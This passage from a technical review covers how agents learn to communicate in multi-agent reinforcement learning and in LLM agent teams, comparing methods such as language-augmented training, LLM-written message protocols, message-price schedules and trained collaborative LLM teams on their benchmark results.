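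A designer can avoid this by choosing which details matter. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a hand-written program called an oracle turns each observation into a short phrase such as "Prey South East". The vocabulary has 6 to 11 words, depending on the task. Agents learn to write these phrases while they learn to act, using the loss

$$L_{capt} = -\sum_k \log \hat p(t_k\mid o, t_0,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

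where $t_k$ is word $k$ of the phrase for observation $o$. If the decoder gives the three correct words probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the loss is 1.71. Another loss trains agents to understand phrases by giving a phrase and its matching observations similar internal vectors. To keep any loss from dominating, the method divides each by its value at the previous update.

Over seven runs on each of five tasks, the language-trained agents always finished ahead of silent agents and of three kinds of agents that invented their own messages. They learned faster on three tasks. They struggled early in training on Coordinated Placement, where two agents must find and stand on landmarks of the same colour and the only reward is a penalty of 1 per step. Knowing how to describe a landmark doesn't teach an agent what to do when its teammate describes one, which may be why the slow start remained.

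Further tests on an 18 × 18 predator-prey grid help explain the gain. Agents that wrote their own phrases did about as well as agents with the same language training that sent the oracle's perfect phrases, so learning to write wasn't the bottleneck. Agents that sent raw observations did worse than those that sent phrases, although observations contain more information. As an earlier section noted, language training also helped agents that couldn't send anything, so better messages explain only part of the gain.

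Another way to steady the receiver's learning is to finish training the sender first. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models*, Martinez, Li and colleagues (2025) train a sender on a range of small grid tasks to predict the next observation, the reward and the end of the episode. An extra loss rewards influence on the receiver only when the receiver's action was better than expected, which avoids the problem with plain influence rewards. They then freeze the sender and train a new receiver on an unseen task.

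On a task with a locked door, a new receiver paired with a pretrained sender reached 90% of the best possible performance after 1.0 million steps, compared with 2.3 million for an agent without a sender. On a task with moving obstacles, both needed 1.5 million. These figures leave out the sender's pretraining. The sender and receiver see the same observation, so the messages can't add private information. The result is therefore evidence that a fixed, useful input speeds up learning, but weaker evidence about teams whose members see different things.

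### Sending plans on the two-goal grid

The agents that Hill and colleagues call engineered send a compressed plan of their own moves. At each step:

1. A network turns the agent's last four observations and its teammate's latest message into a vector $z$.
2. The policy picks the agent's real move from $z$.
3. In parallel, the same policy picks an imagined move, and a transition network computes the next $z$. The agent repeats this for three imagined steps.
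4. An attention layer and two further layers summarise the three imagined vectors. Eight outputs then pick one of eight symbols each, which makes a 24-bit message.

Hill and colleagues call the part of their network that predicts future steps a world model, but they describe no loss that compares its predictions with what happens. The team's reward trains the whole network, and messages are learned the same way as actions. The predicted vectors could therefore encode a useful plan, or the world model could just be adding layers to the message network.

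The table gives success rates in percent. The last column is an estimate of how often two agents would succeed by moving at random.

| Grid | No messages | One learned bit | Compressed plan | Random moves (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.0 | 30.8 | 99.9 | 3 |
| 15 × 15 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 96.5 | 0.7 |

On the smaller grid, two wandering agents stand on different goals at any given step with probability 2 in 10,000. Over a 200-step episode, this happens 0.04 times on average. Some episodes include more than one such step, so by this estimate about 3% of episodes would succeed.

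The silent learner did worse than that, so it must have learned something harmful, such as always walking into the same wall. Comparing against it is therefore a poor way to measure the value of communication. The comparison between plans and single bits is more informative because it doesn't depend on this baseline.

On a 6 × 6 grid, the single bit contributed little once training was over. Blanking the messages lowered success by less than one percentage point when agents could see everything, and from 31.9% to 30.3% when they could see only three cells away. The messages did influence behaviour. In the fully visible version, agent 1 moved up 13.5% of the time after a 0 and 4.5% after a 1. Hill and colleagues didn't blank the messages on the larger grids, or the plans on any grid, so it is unclear how much of the 99.9% depends on the content of the plans.

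Message size doesn't seem to explain the advantage of plans either. When Hill and colleagues enlarged the unstructured channel, agents succeeded more than 1% of the time only when the message was one token with two or three possible symbols. Two one-bit tokens failed, as did one token with five symbols. Four tokens with 100 symbols each also failed, although they can carry about 27 bits, slightly more than a plan. A larger vocabulary gives both agents more to explore before any symbol has a meaning.

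A cleaner test would keep the eight outputs and the number of layers but remove the imagined steps, to show whether planning helps or a better message network is enough. The learners with unstructured messages were also sensitive to their setup. Making their hidden layers larger or smaller slowed training or stopped it from converging, and they failed on a version of the task where each agent could see only its teammate's goal. A gap of 69 points is probably real even though the study doesn't report the number of runs. It also doesn't report the number of training steps, so no direct measurement supports its claim that plans are more sample efficient.

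### Protocols written by a language model

A language model may be able to replace the expert needed to design a protocol by hand. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) give GPT-4.1 a description of the task and of each number in the agents' observations and in the true state. GPT-4.1 then generates a Python function that turns observations into messages. Their method, LMAC, runs this function throughout training without calling GPT-4.1 again. The meaning of the messages is fixed in advance, so the agents only have to learn how to use them.

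Before training, LMAC improves the function twice. A separate network tries to reconstruct the true state from each agent's history and messages, using 5,000 logged episodes. A number in the state counts as recovered if its squared error is below a threshold $\alpha$. In the first improvement, the language model receives the recovery rates and adds the missing information. In the second, it receives the differences between agents and adds information that only some of them have.

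In one StarCraft task, an Overseer that can't fight sees an enemy Roach, and ten Banelings spread over the map have to reach it. In the first version of the protocol, the Overseer sends the Roach's position relative to itself, which doesn't help a Baneling that doesn't know where the Overseer is. The second version adds cues about the Overseer's own position, and the third adds a fixed reference point and labels for the units each agent sees. Over a set of StarCraft maps that need communication, the average win rate was 68.5% with the first version, 77.8% with the second and 82.9% with the third.

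The content of LMAC's messages mattered more than the rest of the method. When Bae and colleagues kept LMAC's training but replaced its messages with TarMAC's, the win rate on the Overseer map fell from 96.2% to 25.2%, close to the 22.5% that TarMAC reached alone.

The gains were smaller on SMACv2, where units and positions change in every battle. These are win rates in percent after 3 million steps, averaged over five seeds:

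| Method | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent QMIX | 61.7 | 48.4 | 34.8 |
| QMIX, every agent broadcasts its observation | 18.4 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| MAIC | 63.8 | 51.9 | 38.6 |
| LMAC | 67.9 | 58.0 | 42.2 |
| QMIX with the true state | 64.8 | 56.4 | 40.1 |

LMAC beat the silent team by 6 to 10 points. It also finished slightly ahead of agents that received the true state. That gap must come from learning, since knowing the true state can't lower the best possible return. Teams that broadcast every observation did far worse than silent ones, but in Zhao and colleagues' 10-million-step tests, full observation beat silence on all three unit types. This would fit full observation overtaking silence somewhere between 3 and 10 million steps, but the two studies use different implementations.

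Part of LMAC's lead may come from tuning. Bae and colleagues report its results with the best threshold $\alpha$, while the other methods used their published settings. Across five thresholds, LMAC's average win rate on the communication maps ranged from 77.2% to 82.9%. That spread of about 6 points is too small to explain the gap on the Overseer map, but it is about as large as the gain on the Terran map.

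The language model costs about $0.23 per protocol. Training on the Overseer map took 8 hours 47 minutes, compared with 5 hours 42 minutes for silent QMIX. The logged episodes also add environment steps. If each episode lasts 40 steps, 5,000 of them add 200,000 steps, a tenth of the 2 million in that run. Data from agents that acted at random gave almost the same win rates, so the episodes don't need to come from a good team.

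### Introducing the price of messages later

When messages carry a penalty, agents can stop sending them before they have learned to use them. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ReSCOM*, let agents learn what to send first and when to send it later. Each agent has a gate that decides whether to request messages from its teammates, and the reward that trains the gate is

$$r^i_{c,t} = r^i_t - \lambda(t)\,c\,g^i_t$$

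where $r^i_t$ is the task reward, $c=0.2$ is the price of a request, and $g^i_t$ is 1 if agent $i$ makes one. The schedule $\lambda(t)$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first $\tau=8{,}000$ episodes. A separate critic trains the moves and the content of the messages on the task reward alone, so the price never affects them directly.

Wei and colleagues tried three schedules for the penalty on each request. After 2,000 episodes, a quarter of the way through, the penalty is 0.05 under a linear schedule and 0.10 under a square-root schedule. Under a delayed schedule, it is zero until episode 8,000 and the full 0.20 from then on.

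The reason for the schedule is clearest in a task where four drones have to cover landmarks. Two of the drones can't see anything and should always ask for messages, which they learned to do with a schedule. Without one, the average request rate dropped below 20% early in training, and one of the blind drones almost stopped asking. The benefit of messages was then still smaller than the penalty for requesting them, so the drones cut back on requests before they had learned to use the messages.

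The table compares average rewards over five runs. The figure with a schedule is for the best of the three.

| Task | With a schedule | Full price from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Four drones | 14.7 | −6.9 |
| Ten drones | −13.0 | −32.7 |
| Cars at a junction | 7.3 | 6.0 |

Picking the best of three schedules slightly favours the method, but all three beat using the full message penalty from the start on the junction task, and the gaps on the drone tasks are much larger than the spread between runs. The delayed schedule was the best for ten drones, even though reward dropped temporarily when the penalty began, because the gates started out requesting messages almost at random. The comparisons don't include a team that never communicates, so they show how to learn with a message penalty, but not whether the messages improved returns enough to justify it.

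Starting with easier conditions is an older idea. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained on Traffic Junction with few cars for the first 100 epochs, then raised the arrival rate from 0.05 to 0.2 over the next 100. This makes the whole task easier at first, not just the communication. Wei and colleagues describe their curriculum as the first for learning to communicate, but *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (2022) had already rewarded agents for communicating in one phase and later penalized them to keep them within a budget. That study found that using rewards to train agents to send less gave highly variable results.

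The length of the schedule also matters. In the four-drone task, rewards were highest at $\tau=8{,}000$ and lower at both 4,000 and 16,000. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the best value varies between tasks and that choosing it usually requires expert knowledge. Finding it by trial and error takes extra training runs, which can offset some of the training the schedule saves.

### How much each remedy assumes

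The remedies ask for different kinds of prior knowledge, and some need information during training that a team of physical robots might not have.

| Remedy | What the designer must know | What training needs |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling and listening losses (Eccles and colleagues) | Nothing about the task, only loss weights and an entropy target | Each agent's own experience |
| Reconstruction (*Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*) | That observations are worth sending | Each agent's own experience and the messages |
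| Human language (*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*) | Which facts matter, and a program that puts them into words | Labelled observations and a central critic |
| Frozen sender (Martinez and colleagues) | A set of related tasks | Pretraining on those tasks |
| Plans (Hill and colleagues) | That teammates need to know one another's intentions | The team reward |
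| Written protocol (Bae and colleagues) | The meaning of the inputs | The true state and logged episodes |
| Price schedule (Wei and colleagues) | Roughly how long agents need to learn to use messages | Central critics |

The first two need the least knowledge, but the learner or the observation determines what is sent, which is a weakness when the channel is small and most of what an agent sees is irrelevant. A written protocol can select the relevant facts, but only if somebody can describe the inputs. Bae and colleagues found that a much shorter description worked nearly as well on two maps, although it still listed what kind of information each part of the observation held. For raw images, they would first need another system to identify the objects.

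In the language method, the designer solves much of the problem by writing the oracle. If the oracle can run during execution, agents can send its output. In the predator-prey test, agents that sent the oracle's phrases matched agents that wrote their own only if the senders also trained on the language losses; otherwise they did worse. The language losses therefore seem useful even when the oracle is always available.

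## What happens when agents already share a language?

Agents built from language models can understand one another's messages before any joint training, so they largely avoid the joint exploration problem. A receiver doesn't have to learn by trial and error what "edit this file" means. Bae and colleagues used a language model to design messages for other learners, whereas here the language models are the agents. Most research on language-model agents only prompts them, without changing their weights, but two studies from October 2026 also train them.

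A shared language doesn't guarantee higher returns. A message can help only if it gives the receiver new information that could change its action. The formula for a message's value also assumes that the receiver picks the best action given what it has read, which a language model may not do.

### Prompting only: a receiver with and without a message

In *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison that most of this research leaves out. A sender sees a broad context, such as the state of a code repository and a log of earlier failures, while a receiver sees only a local view and has to choose the next action. The receiver is Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, and the main sender is a Qwen model with 80 billion. Messages can hold up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. An answer counts as correct if it names both the right target,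 such as a file or function, and the right kind of action.

ContextBench and RepoBench cover work on code repositories, τ-bench simulates customer service, BFCL tests whether the agent chooses the right function to call, and ToolSandbox tests the use of tools whose effects persist. The figures are percentages of correct next actions.

| Benchmark | No message | Message from the 80B model | Message from another 9B model | Whole context instead of a message |
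|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench | 63.3 | 77.5 | 56.5 | 29.4 |
| RepoBench | 64.2 | 83.3 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| τ-bench | 13.9 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| BFCL | 98.0 | 75.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| ToolSandbox | 88.9 | 65.3 | 91.7 | 90.3 |

The repository gains persisted on larger samples of about 2,400 steps each, at 17 points for ContextBench and 16 for RepoBench. On BFCL, the receiver alone was right 98% of the time, so a message could add at most 2 points, and it instead lowered accuracy by 23 points. The message turned a right answer into a wrong one in 24 cases and a wrong answer into a right one in one case.

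Xie and colleagues attribute the losses to the combination of receiver, task and message format. I think the sender accounts for more of the losses than that suggests. With messages from the 9B model instead of the 80B one, the loss on ToolSandbox disappeared and the loss on BFCL shrank to 7 points. When GPT-5.4 wrote the messages and OpenAI models received them, ToolSandbox scores rose to 99% or 100%. When OpenAI models received the Qwen sender's messages, their average on ToolSandbox fell from 88% with the first 4 tokens to 25% with all 128. That test used only 20 steps, chosen partly because the sender had failed on them, so it exaggerates the harm, but it does suggest that the content of those messages was bad.

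Several controls narrow down the explanation:

- The length limit cut off 404 of the 480 ContextBench messages. The gain was 11 points for those and 33 for the other 76, so the cut didn't create the gain and may have reduced it.
- On the 100 ContextBench steps where every version used at most 8,192 input tokens, a message still beat no message (79% against 61%), and the whole context still did worst (28%). An overfull context window therefore can't explain the pattern.
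- Eight receivers got identical messages, which removes differences between senders. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-9B were right 73% of the time, GLM-5 38% and MiniMax-M2.5 4%. GLM-5 named the right file as often as DeepSeek-R1 did, but then often chose the wrong kind of action.

In a test similar to the last one, GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.5 often chose to read a file when the scoring expected an edit, though reading first is often sensible. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the receiver alone named the right file about 90% of the time but scored 0% because it chose to read files or run tests. Messages raised the score to 52%, but a message containing only the word "edit" might have produced much of that gain. These scores measure one action at a time, not whether the agents finish the task, so they aren't returns.

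### Why a complete message can still fail

Xie and colleagues also prove that a message can be much shorter than the original context and keep all the information relevant to choosing the right action, yet still leave the receiver doing little better than guessing.

The context contains a number from 0 to 7 and a lot of irrelevant text. The right action is A for 0 to 3 and B for 4 to 7. The receiver can only compare a number with a cut-off, which is enough to choose correctly every time from the original numbers. The sender drops the irrelevant text and renumbers what remains, so that 0, 1, 2, 3 become 0, 2, 4, 6 and 4, 5, 6, 7 become 1, 3, 5, 7. Each new number still stands for exactly one old one, so no relevant information is lost. But the right action is now A for even numbers and B for odd numbers, and the best cut-off gives the right action for only five of the eight. With a longer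 list of numbers, this share falls towards one half.

A language model is far more flexible than a cut-off rule, so the proof shows only that such failures are possible. To see whether something similar happens in practice, Xie and colleagues replaced plain labels in the messages with indirect ones that stood for the same target and action. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points on τ-bench, 6 on ContextBench and 3.5 on ToolSandbox, and didn't change on BFCL. So the form of a message matters, though in this test it mattered less than having a useful message at all.

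Messages also add to the tokens agents read at every step. On ContextBench, the two agents together read about 16,400 tokens per step, compared with 6,900 for the receiver alone. Xie and colleagues built a selector that decides when to send a message. On 300 stored steps, it reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 65.0% for never sending and 78.7% for always sending, and it used 46% fewer tokens than always sending.

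### Prompting only: where information goes missing

A wrong answer may mean that the message format couldn't hold the necessary information, that the sender left it out, or that the receiver misused it. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, separate these failures with small synthetic tasks for which they can calculate the best possible prediction exactly.

In the compatibility task, one agent knows what a customer ordered and another knows what arrived. Suppose there are two equally likely types of connector. Each agent estimates a 50% chance of a match whichever type it sees, so exchanging estimates reveals nothing, while exchanging the types shows whether they match, as in the exclusive-or game. In the full version, which adds capacity and temperature, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers out of 60, and passing on the facts gave 60 out of 60.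 Both Qwen models in the test reported exactly correct probabilities, so the errors came from sharing probabilities instead of facts.

Probabilities are enough when the agents' private clues are independent of one another given the true state and the public information. The receiver then only has to avoid counting public information several times. If $O_i$ is agent $i$'s odds and $O_S$ the odds from public information alone, the correct combination for $n$ agents is

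$$O = \frac{\prod_i O_i}{O_S^{\,n-1}}.$$

Suppose a public inspection that is right 75% of the time reports a fault, which makes the odds of a fault 3. Three agents each have a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. Two sensors report a fault and one doesn't, so the agents' odds are 7, 7 and 9/7. Multiplying them gives 63, or a 98% chance of a fault, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by $3^2$ removes the two extra counts and gives the correct odds of 7, or an 87.5% chance.

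An agent can also fail to send evidence because it doesn't know what matters. In the lookup task, one agent holds a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry counts. If the table holder has to speak without knowing the question, it needs about one bit per entry. If the other agent asks first, a 64-entry table takes 6 bits for the question and 1 for the answer. With a limit of 64 tokens, a fixed rule that sent as many rows as would fit got 74 out of 100 answers right, while asking first got all 100 right. Combining the agents' probabilities, which carry no information here, got 52 right, so this is also a rare case with a visible gain over agents that say almost nothing.

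But asking first isn't always better. When Chu and Shen wrote the table in hexadecimal, which packs four entries into one character, the whole table fitted and both methods answered all 50 sampled cases correctly. Asking first also helps only if the agent does ask. Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges, and the ask-first method gave 35 right answers, compared with 37 for the fixed rule.

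The evidence for misuse is weaker. With 1,024 entries, the full table still fitted into 256 tokens, but Qwen3.5-27B answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly when sent the table, against all 25 when the agents asked first. The three-case difference could be luck, but the model got all 25 right with identical prompts and eight times the reasoning allowance, which suggests that it had the information but too few tokens to reason with it. Asking first used about eight times as many tokens of computation as sending the table, even though its messages were the shortest.

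### Prompting only: discussion as a chance to try again

*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies joint decisions in which each agent sees part of the problem. Either two agents plan a menu from the ingredients and the guests' tastes, or three agents divide up tasks under resource limits. They talk for up to six rounds. The score is the reward as a percentage of the best possible reward, and a plan that breaks a constraint scores 0.

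There is no silent team, so the study can't show what messages add. It does compare teams with one agent that receives all the observations and decides in a single round. On the menu task with numerical information, GPT-5.1 teams came close to that agent (95.6 against 96.7), but GPT-4.1-mini teams scored 12.1 against 94.6, mostly because their menus were invalid. Task allocation gave a stranger result:

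| Model | Split information, discussion | All information, one agent | All information, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

GPT-4.1-mini teams with split information did better than one agent that knew everything. Discussion helped even when every agent already had all the observations, so some of its benefit can't come from passing on information. Wang and colleagues found cases where agents used the discussion to correct mistakes. They had also switched off the models' internal reasoning, which the discussion may have partly replaced. Letting the single agent revise its plan for six rounds would be a fairer comparison and might remove much of the teams' advantage.

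### Training agents that already talk

*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies both prompted and trained teams. The researchers turn legal, financial, medical and software documents into problems and identify a minimal set of facts for each, so that the answer is unreliable if any one is missing. They also check that no participant can solve the problem alone. Like Traffic Junction without vision, these tasks are designed to require communication.

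Even with a shared language, prompted teams solved 22.9 percentage points fewer problems than a single model given all the facts, averaged over eight models. Success fell by another 19.9 points when participants also had to find their facts in longer documents.

Some messages lowered the success rate. On a set of tax problems, Park and colleagues gave source documents to the participants who held none of the necessary facts, and success fell from 69.7% to 22.5%. They then reran only the final decision, using the same messages. Success was 21.2% with all the messages and 68.9% when the messages from those participants were removed.

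Park and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GPT-5.5 graded only the final decision, and that grade was the reward. A shared policy learned from 538 finance problems what to say, who should speak next and when to stop. Its score on new problems with four participants rose from 25.5 to 40.8 across three runs, with a standard deviation of 8.8. The share of episodes in which everyone spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%.

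Better communication explains only part of that. On 40 validation problems, swapping in the trained team's conversation raised the score by about 7 points, while swapping in its final decision-maker made no significant difference. But on the new four-participant problems, the trained conversations didn't contain significantly more of the necessary facts. Trained teams also finished with a decision more often, which raises the score by itself. In a separate experiment on contracts, a trained coordinator learned to question every participant. It also did this on merger agreements, but the score there rose only from 5.1 to 5.6.

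### What training costs

A reward for the final result gives little guidance about individual messages, as RIAL showed. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, reward each message for what it tells the teammates. In their training game, a team has to pick the best of four options from a table of ratings, and each agent sees only part of the table. A program calculates the probability that each agent should give to the correct option $y^*$, given what it knows, $K_i$. The team's surprisal is

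$$\Phi = -\sum_i \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i),$$

and a message earns credit for lowering it. If a rating raises that probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates, the message is worth two bits before further adjustments. Repeating a known rating is worth nothing, and an invented one earns a penalty. Questions earn credit for what a truthful answer would reveal. The sender therefore gets useful feedback even if its teammates ignore the message. This resembles the signalling loss of Eccles and colleagues, except that it rewards only information relevant to the decision.

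Chen and colleagues trained three models and tested them on seven other collaboration tasks. The table gives the average gain per task over the untrained model, in points out of 100.

| Model | Reward for the final result only | Reward for information |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.4 | 4.0 |

These gains are modest, and they show the value of a better training signal. They don't measure the value of messages, because every team in the comparison could communicate. The four runs behind each score seem to be repeated tests after a single training run, so the gains could be due to a lucky training run.

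Training used 180 games in three rounds of 60, a small number by the standards of earlier sections, and took about 15 hours. Each game requires a lot of computation, though, because the model writes 16 candidate messages at every turn and 8 candidate answers at every private decision. From the mix of game lengths, I estimate about 45,000 messages and 27,000 answers per run. The reward for the final result was tested with the same procedure, so it might catch up with more games.

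Comparing the 180 games with the thousands of episodes that DIAL needed would be misleading, because the 180 games leave out the pretraining in which the language models learned to use language from enormous amounts of text. A team that can use an existing model doesn't have to repeat that pretraining, but this doesn't help small robots or fast game agents that can't run a model with billions of parameters.
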